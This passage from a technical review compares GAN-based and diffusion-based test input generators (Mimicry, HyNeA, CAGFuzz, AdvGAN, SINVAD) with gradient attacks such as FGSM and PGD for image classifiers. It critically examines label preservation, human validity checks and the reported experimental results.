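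StyleGAN makes more convincing pictures than the simple GANs above and gives more control over them. It splits the latent vector into layers, where the early layers mostly set an object's shape and the later ones its colour. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that uses StyleGAN to blend the latent vectors of two classes, such as 5 and 6, until the classifier scores the two classes almost equally.

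For each of five datasets, about 20 people judged ten images generated by Mimicry. They found 97% of the handwritten digits valid, but only 71% of the ImageNet images. They agreed with the original label much less often, for 46% of the handwritten digits, 47% of the CIFAR-10 images and 19% of the ImageNet ones. Mimicry looks for images between two classes, so losing the original label isn't necessarily a defect. A picture halfway between a 5 and a 6 may have no single right answer. In 42% of judgments on handwritten digits, people saw the second class instead. On ImageNet, however, they saw either of the two intended classes in only 25% of cases, so most of those images were not useful examples of the boundary either.

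A small adjustment may help. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pull each StyleGAN latent vector $w$ toward the average vector $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi (w - \bar{w}).$$

At $\psi = 1$ the vector doesn't change, and at $\psi = 0.6$ it moves 40% of the way to the average. Images generated from vectors near the average tend to look more typical of their class, but also more alike.

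Two assessors looked at 25 failing images for each setting and decided whether each was a valid example of its original class. For handwritten digits, the share that passed rose from 44% without the adjustment to 80% at $\psi = 0.6$, while a measure of variety fell by about a fifth. For CIFAR-10, the share rose from 52% to 68%, a difference of four images that could easily be chance. For pictures of clothes, 92% passed even without the adjustment. The method is very easy to try, so the result for digits deserves a larger test.

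*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, a tool that attaches an extra network to a diffusion model. HyNeA uses gradients to adjust only that network until the classifier fails, and penalises any difference between the new image and the original. On ImageNet, people judged that 79% of HyNeA's images kept their original label, compared with 46% for the diffusion-based search by Maryam and colleagues and 29% for Mimicry.

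Using diffusion doesn't by itself ensure that an image keeps its label, since two diffusion-based tools gave such different results. HyNeA's penalty on large changes may matter more, but the study doesn't test it separately. The human check was also small, with 20 valid responses covering 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry but only 4 from the older diffusion search. Agreement between the assessors was just 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

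HyNeA also weakens the argument that GANs are faster. Against one ImageNet classifier, it took 94 seconds per test on average and Mimicry took 109. HyNeA used gradients to choose how to change the picture, so it tried about 25 versions per test, whereas Mimicry tried about 2,500. On photographs of faces, Mimicry took 52 seconds and HyNeA took 221, but Mimicry made the classifier fail in only 1% of attempts.

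### Looking real, looking edited and keeping the label

In some studies, people judge whether an image looks altered rather than whether it keeps its label. For *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people on images from six attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. People noticed the changes made by all six. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, consistently flagged the images from four. A picture of a purple dog may look edited and still show a dog, so these ratings don't measure how often the images kept their label.

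However, SCOOTER offers a useful definition of label preservation. Let $m(x)$ be the label that people most often give to image $x$. The altered image $x'$ keeps its label when $m(x') = m(x)$. If the original is a 5, and 12 of 20 people see a 5 in the altered image while 8 see a 6, the image keeps its label, but the tester also learns from the split that it is ambiguous. Two assessors per image are too few to show how opinion is divided.

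It also matters a great deal whether people check all the generated images or only the failures. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) generates tests without searching for failures. One model captions a photograph, and a language model changes a detail in the caption that shouldn't affect the label, for example by turning a yellow bird blue. A diffusion model then generates an image from the new caption, using the edges of the original photograph to preserve the layout.

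People confirmed the original label for 99.7% of a sample of these ImageNet images, and for 82.7% of the images that the classifier got wrong. The second figure is fairer to compare with the GAN results above, because those studies also showed people only the failures. It is still much higher than most of those results, perhaps because DILLEMA never pushes an image toward another class.

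## How do GAN-generated inputs compare with gradient-based perturbations?

People confirmed the original labels of handwritten digits far more often when a tool had changed individual pixels than when it had searched a generator for test inputs. Many pixel-changing tools build on the FGSM and PGD attacks. These attacks use the tested model's gradients to decide which way to change each pixel, and they limit the size of the change.

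### How FGSM and PGD change an image

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $J$ is the error of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one number per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel would raise the error and negative if it would lower it. FGSM uses only the sign, so it moves every pixel by the same amount, $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the error.

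Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model classifies it as "5" if the score $2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$ is positive and "6" if it is negative. The score is 0.3, so the model correctly classifies the image as "5". To lower the score, FGSM darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the pixels become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the score drops to −0.3, and the model classifies the image as "6".

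The score fell by $0.1 \times (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6$. In general, it moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of their weights. A digit image has 784 pixels, so even with an average weight of 0.05, a step of 0.1 moves the score by about 3.9. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small pixel changes to add up in the same way. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, one of their digit networks misclassified 89.4% of the images perturbed by FGSM.

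Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, which helps because real networks are only roughly linear:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

$L$ is again the error, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ caps the total change to each pixel at the limit. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and a limit of 0.1, three steps in the same direction would change a pixel by 0.12, so $\Pi$ reduces the change to 0.1.

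Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images, but with very similar errors. The team inferred that other attacks based on gradients would rarely do much better. They then used PGD to train more robust networks, by solving

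$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes. PGD looks for the worst change to each training image, and training then adjusts the network to reduce the error on it. This is called adversarial training, though it involves no GAN. Against the strongest attacks the team tried, the resulting networks still classified over 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

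### A limit on the change is an assumption about the label

Neither attack checks whether the altered image still shows a 5. The tester assumes that it does because the change is small, which amounts to a metamorphic relation:

$$M(x + \delta) = M(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

$M$ is the tested model, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points, and this rule substitutes for an oracle.

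The assumption is safer when $\epsilon$ is small. For photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record, which seems unlikely to change what a photograph shows. For digits they used 0.25, arguing that nearly every pixel is either ink or background and that people can still read the result. Others use 0.3, which leaves black and white pixels at least 0.4 apart but could make a faint grey stroke disappear into the background. At 0.5, an attack could turn every digit into the same blank grey square.

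A limit on perturbation size can also hide errors where the model keeps its old answer even though the correct label has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies small changes that cause such errors. A tester who assumes that every change within the limit preserves the label would count these errors as passes.

The assumption has become more of a problem as models have improved. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network with 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that this network got wrong. Similarly, in DeepJanus's tests on digits and roads, the inputs that made the better model fail were more often invalid. Such false alarms should be very rare for an undefended photograph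 classifier that fails after a change of 0.007.

### AdvGAN, a GAN limited to small changes

AdvGAN is a cross between the two approaches. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator $G$ that takes an image $x$ and outputs a small change $G(x)$ to add to it. AdapFuzzer later used much the same design. The training objective has three parts,

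$$L = L_{adv} + \alpha L_{GAN} + \beta L_{hinge}.$$

- $L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell(x + G(x), t)$ is small when the tested model gives the wrong answer $t$ that the attacker wants.
- $L_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log(1 - D(x + G(x)))$ is the usual GAN contest, in which a discriminator $D$ tries to tell altered images from real ones.
- $L_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)$ penalises changes whose overall size exceeds $c$.

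If $c$ is 2 and the generator produces a change of size 2.5, the hinge loss is 0.5. The loss drops to zero once the size is down to 2. In experiments on digits, Xiao and colleagues also capped the change to each pixel at 0.3. With all three parts, 98.3% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator.

FGSM and PGD need the tested model's gradients for every new image, while AdvGAN needs them only to train its generator. Once trained, AdvGAN altered 1,000 images in under 0.01 seconds, excluding training time, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM. If a tester can see only the model's outputs, AdvGAN can train a copy of the model and attack that. On CIFAR-10, about 10% to 13% of the attacks carried over to the real model when the copy was trained only on ordinary images. Repeatedly updating the copy with the model's outputs for AdvGAN's images raised this to about 80%.

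AdvGAN also did better than PGD against Mądry and colleagues' public digit network, where AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.9% and PGD reduced it to about 93.7%. But Mądry and colleagues report that their strongest attacks reduced it to just over 89%, so AdvGAN's advantage may depend mostly on how many steps and restarts PGD uses.

To test realism, Xiao and colleagues showed people 100 pairs of high-resolution photographs, one original and one altered. People chose the altered photograph as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Each pixel could change by at most 0.01, so the images might have looked just as real without a discriminator. Like PGD, AdvGAN still relies on keeping the change small so that the label stays the same.

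The next table compares these attacks with some of the GAN-based methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Access to the tested model | Work for each new test | Why the label should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | Gradients for every image | One gradient, or dozens | The pixels barely change |
| AdvGAN | Gradients during training only | One pass through the generator | The pixels barely change |
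| CAGFuzz | Neuron activations | A round trip through a CycleGAN, plus checks | VGG-19 finds the images similar |
| Latent vector search | Answers and confidence scores | Often hundreds of generated images | The latent vector barely changes |
| DeepRoad | Outputs only | One translation | The translation should keep the road |

### CAGFuzz's count of errors

Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione ran one of the few direct comparisons. They took 2,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets and altered them with FGSM, DeepHunter's transformations, DeepXplore and their own tool, CAGFuzz, which uses a CycleGAN to translate an image to another domain and back.

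| Dataset | CAGFuzz | DeepHunter's transformations | FGSM | DeepXplore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 894 | 670 | 162 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 284 | 193 | 69 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 720 | 456 | 278 | 18 |
| Total errors in 6,000 images | 1,898 | 1,319 | 509 | 72 |

CAGFuzz found errors in 32% of its images and FGSM in 8%. However, the description of the experiment doesn't give FGSM's step size, and a larger step causes more errors. FGSM caused errors in the digit network on 162 of 2,000 images, or 8%, compared with 89.4% in an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues at $\epsilon = 0.25$. On CIFAR-10, FGSM caused errors on 3% of images, compared with 87% in their experiment at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The networks differed, but gaps this wide suggest that the CAGFuzz team used a much smaller step, and a larger one could easily have put FGSM first. A fair comparison would let both tools alter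 images by the same amount, measured by how often people still see the original object.

The DeepHunter column covers only the team's own version of eight of DeepHunter's image transformations, without DeepHunter's methods for choosing which images to alter and which results to keep.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) is designed to find inputs on which several models for the same task disagree. For example, it uses gradients to alter a picture of a red car that two networks both recognise, until only one of them still classifies it as a car. It also tries to activate neurons that earlier inputs didn't. Disagreement serves as the oracle, because if one self-driving car turns left and the others turn right, at least one is probably wrong. The tester needs no labels, but would miss any mistake that all the models share.

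DeepXplore took less than a second on average to find an input that exposed a mistake, running on a laptop. In one test, a slightly darkened road image made a driving model turn right into a guardrail instead of left. Users can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting.

The count of 72 errors for DeepXplore in the CAGFuzz experiment is very strange. If a finished DeepXplore test makes three networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so their average failure rate should be at least a third, but the rate in the experiment was 1.2%. Perhaps the team counted unfinished tests, or used a network that DeepXplore had not been comparing. Either way, the count is poor evidence about how well DeepXplore finds disagreements.

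### What retraining repairs

In the small retraining experiment described earlier, Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione also tested whether images made with one network's gradients help other networks. The test covered six networks, and they used FGSM to make a separate set of images for each. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Before | FGSM images made for this network | FGSM images made for the other two (average) | CAGFuzz images |
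|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 59.0% | 70.6% | 67.6% | 72.6% |
| LeNet-4 (digits) | 62.6% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 72.0% |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 60.6% | 71.0% | 67.0% | 74.3% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 19.0% | 28.2% | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| VGG-19 (CIFAR-10) | 10.0% | 25.6% | 19.9% | 27.0% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 15.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 39.2% |

Every network gained more from FGSM images made for it than from those made for other networks. CAGFuzz images, which don't depend on any network's gradients, helped about as much as the tailored FGSM images. This supports the CAGFuzz paper's claim that its images are easier to reuse.

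The evidence that CAGFuzz beats tailored FGSM images is much weaker. The test sets contained only 40 digits and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, so the differences come to one or two images. VGG-19 started at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes, so it had learned almost nothing before the extra images were added.

The experiment also doesn't test whether retraining on FGSM images helps a network resist FGSM, which is the main reason to do it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it reduced one network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, while the error rate on ordinary digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate on FGSM images at 86% to 90%, so the direction in which pixels change matters far more than whether they change.

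### The 2025 comparison of four generators

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, April 2025) compared DeepHunter, DeepFault, AdvGAN and SINVAD on three networks. DeepHunter and DeepFault alter pixels. DeepFault finds the neurons that are most active when the network makes mistakes, then changes the image to activate them. SINVAD searches the latent space of an autoencoder.

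Each tool started from 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset. In the table, the first percentage is the share of original images for which the tool found at least one failure, and the second is the share of all its generated images that failed. *Perceptual distance* is a neural network's estimate of how different the new image looks from the original, so a lower value means they look more alike. *Size of change* is the average difference in pixel values, with its standard deviation in brackets.

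| Dataset | Tool | Originals with a failure | Generated images that failed | Perceptual distance | Size of change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.2% | 0.45 | 2.50 (0.64) | 2.2 |
| Digits | DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 (0.02) | 0.2 |
| Digits | AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 3.83 (0.52) | 15.6 |
| Digits | SINVAD | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 9.41 (1.45) | 57.6 |
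| CIFAR-10 | DeepHunter | 72.0% | 6.0% | 0.23 | 4.47 (1.81) | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 7.85 (0.51) | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 5.34 (0.72) | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 28.75 (4.93) | 87.0 |
| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.3% | 0.22 | 12.26 (4.56) | 1,080 |
| ImageNet | DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 5.79 (0.30) | 743 |
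| ImageNet | AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 1.28 (0.10) | 60 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | infinite (0) | 540 |

SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet in the table is misleading. Its autoencoder couldn't handle the larger photographs and produced invalid images, including plain black ones, which counted as failures by the network. Ranking the tools by failure rate alone would put SINVAD first despite these invalid images. The 2022 study by Riccio and Tonella replaced the autoencoder with a GAN for ImageNet, and people judged 60% of those images valid, so the autoencoder was mainly at fault.

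Neither family of tools was better overall. AdvGAN led on digits, while DeepFault led on CIFAR-10 and among the tools that worked on ImageNet. DeepFault's rise from 1% on digits to 90% on CIFAR-10 is probably due largely to its settings, since the team kept each tool's defaults and DeepFault changed the digits only very slightly. AdvGAN reached 32% on ImageNet, whereas Xiao and colleagues reported 100% on similar photographs with a different network.

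The times are misleading for AdvGAN because Mzoughi and colleagues measured them on only ten images per tool. AdvGAN's 15.6 seconds per digit is far slower than its original speed. If nearly all of that is training time, which is needed only once, the 156 seconds for ten digits would average out to about 0.016 seconds each over 10,000 digits.

The perceptual distance that Mzoughi and colleagues call "naturalness" measures how close an image stays to its original. It therefore favours small changes, and a convincing snowy version of a sunny road would score badly. It also can't show whether a 5 has become a 6. The study had no human check and did not include FGSM or PGD, so it can't show how GANs compare with the standard gradient-based attacks.

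Newer work has not filled that gap. In *Balancing Image Quality and Attack Effectiveness in Computer Vision*, Areia (2025) trained a GAN on images that FGSM and three other attacks had altered, to see whether it could learn to produce such images. The GAN's images fooled classifiers up to 89.63% of the time, with perceptual distances as low as 0.23. The main measures were the fooling rate and two automatic image-quality scores, none of which shows whether the original label still applies to the generated image.

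Merabishvili and colleagues did assess validity in 2026, but they compared only two ways of using a StyleGAN. Mixing the latent vectors of two images exposed more faults than changing the vectors at random, and produced images that were more varied and more often valid.

### Why the two kinds of failure differ

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, offer an explanation based on the data manifold. For handwritten digits, the manifold is the set of realistic images, which differ in a fairly small number of ways, such as slant, thickness and shape. A good generator stays close to the manifold because changing the latent vector changes the slant or shape rather than individual pixels.

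The two kinds of search then solve almost the same problem. PGD changes the pixels, and the alternative changes the latent vector $z$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x + \delta), y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)), y).$$

Here $f$ is the tested model and $\mathrm{dec}$ is the generator, which turns the latent vector into an image. Both searches can use gradients, as the tool by Dunn and colleagues does inside BigGAN. "Gradient-based" and "GAN-based" tests therefore differ mainly in what the search is allowed to change.

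To test whether PGD leaves the manifold, Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew, using images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, rotated, sheared and resized. They attacked a classifier with PGD, then searched for the letter image closest to each altered one. It was almost always the original, so PGD had moved the images almost straight off the manifold, adding noise that no choice of font or rotation could produce. The result was similar for handwritten characters, whose manifold they could only approximate.

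Searches that stayed on the manifold also found failures, though with more difficulty, for example by removing the tail from an 8 or the collar from a pullover. The team counts a failure only if the original label is still the most probable one. To help preserve the label, they trained a separate generator for each class, each combining a GAN with a variational autoencoder. This makes a label change less likely than with one generator for all ten digits, but a generator trained only on 5s can still produce a malformed 5 that people read as a 6.

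The team then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. The extra data hardly changed PGD's success rate, but on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as ordinary test errors fell. This suggests that a valid failure from a GAN is an ordinary mistake found by a search, and that more representative training data should make such mistakes rarer.

Retraining gave consistent results. Training on the on-manifold failures improved accuracy on ordinary images, especially when other training data was scarce. The benefit was smaller for clothing images, where the generators were less accurate. Training on PGD images made the classifier more robust but made the task harder to learn. In one set of experiments, the classifier needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy on ordinary images.

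The experiments used small images and small networks, and on photographs of faces most of the "on-manifold" images did not look very realistic. The manifold also depends on the dataset. The background of a scanned digit is perfectly black, so brightening a single pixel there takes the image off the manifold, even though a cheap camera might often produce such pixels.

### GAN-made images against defences for small changes

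If the two kinds of failure differ, a defence against one may not stop the other. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, tested this with what they called *unrestricted* adversarial examples. Their definition is any image $x$ that people can recognise and for which

$$f(x) \ne o(x),$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $o$ is the oracle, in practice a person. No original image needs to be nearby. An attacker who wants to fool a car, they point out, doesn't have to put stickers on a stop sign. The attacker could manufacture a whole new sign in a different size or font.

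They used a GAN that generates digits of a requested class, and searched its latent vectors by minimising

$$L_{wrong} + \lambda_1 L_{near} + \lambda_2 L_{class},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first term, $L_{wrong} = -\log f(y_t \mid x)$, shrinks as the tested classifier $f$ becomes more confident that the generated image $x$ shows the wrong class $y_t$. The second measures how far, on average, the numbers in the latent vector stray beyond a small margin around a random starting point. Penalising this stops the search from always ending with the same image. The third, $L_{class} = -\log c(y_s \mid x)$, shrinks as a separate classifier $c$ becomes more confident in the intended class $y_s$.

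The first targets were two digit classifiers with *certified* defences, which come with a proof that no change below a given size can alter the answer on most images. For the stronger one, the proof covered 94.2% of the test digits at a limit of 0.1 per pixel. Song and colleagues generated 10,000 images that this classifier got wrong and had five people label each. A majority chose the intended class for 88.8% of the images. The proof still holds, but it covers only digits close to one in the test set.

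That 88.8% is far better than the rates of 54% to 58% for two generator-based tools in the 2022 study of handwritten digits. The third term probably helped, because it makes the search less likely to turn a 5 into a 3 that both classifiers would call a 3. Results varied by digit, and people confirmed only 57% of the intended 1s. *AT-GAN* (2019) notes that a second classifier can't guarantee that an image looks realistic to a person, so the method still needs human checks.

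The next targets were networks that had been through adversarial training.

| Task | PGD success rate | GAN search success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Male or female faces | 20.5% | 91.1% |

Song and colleagues warn that the columns aren't directly comparable, partly because PGD could make only small changes. The percentages also seem to measure different things. PGD's rate is the share of a fixed set of test images that it makes the network misclassify. The GAN search can try new starting points, so its rate is instead the share of the images it produces whose label people confirmed. The table shows that many plausible images still fool the network after adversarial training, but not that the network fails on 85% of plausible digits.

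PGD could also fool the certified classifiers if the team let it change each pixel by up to 0.2 or 0.31, but the changes were then easy to see. When people were shown an altered digit next to an ordinary one, they picked out the altered one 88% to 93% of the time for PGD and 77% to 78% of the time for the GAN. Guessing would give 50%, so the GAN's images looked more natural than PGD's, but people could still usually tell them from ordinary digits.

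The GAN's images did not transfer well to other models. Song and colleagues tested the confirmed failures of the adversarially trained digit network on a network of the same design without that training, which classified 95.1% of them correctly. The failures were clearly specific to one network and not caused by difficult digits. Adding noise of up to 0.3 per pixel made the images transfer better, cutting the second network's accuracy to 78.3%. For comparison, the FGSM images that Goodfellow and colleagues made for an adversarially trained network caused an ordinary one to make errors in 40.9% of cases. CAGFuzz's images may be easier to reuse across models because no network's gradients shaped them.

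### Worst-case security or plausible change

PGD suits a tester who wants to know whether someone could deliberately make the model fail by altering an image slightly. This matters for a website that filters uploaded pictures, because the uploader controls every pixel. If PGD breaks the filter on 54% of pictures, an attacker with the same access to the model could too. That figure doesn't measure how often the filter fails on ordinary uploads, since almost nobody would make those exact changes by accident.

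PGD is unsuitable for testing how a steering model performs in snow, because a small limit on the change to each pixel does not allow the road to turn white. A GAN can make that change, but what the result shows depends on whether the tester also searches for failures. DeepRoad translates every frame into typical snow, which gives a rough estimate of how often snow causes failures if the translation is faithful. TACTIC searches for the worst style of snow. Like PGD, this is a worst-case test, though with a different set of allowed changes, and it shows only that a plausible failure exists.

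Security testing can require both GAN-generated inputs and gradient-based perturbations. Passing a PGD test is reassuring only against an attacker who stays within the perturbation limit, which someone who makes a new stop sign does not do. A GAN can search for new signs that fool the model, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A certified defence can prove that no attack using small changes will succeed, but nobody has a comparable proof for every sign that a driver would recognise.
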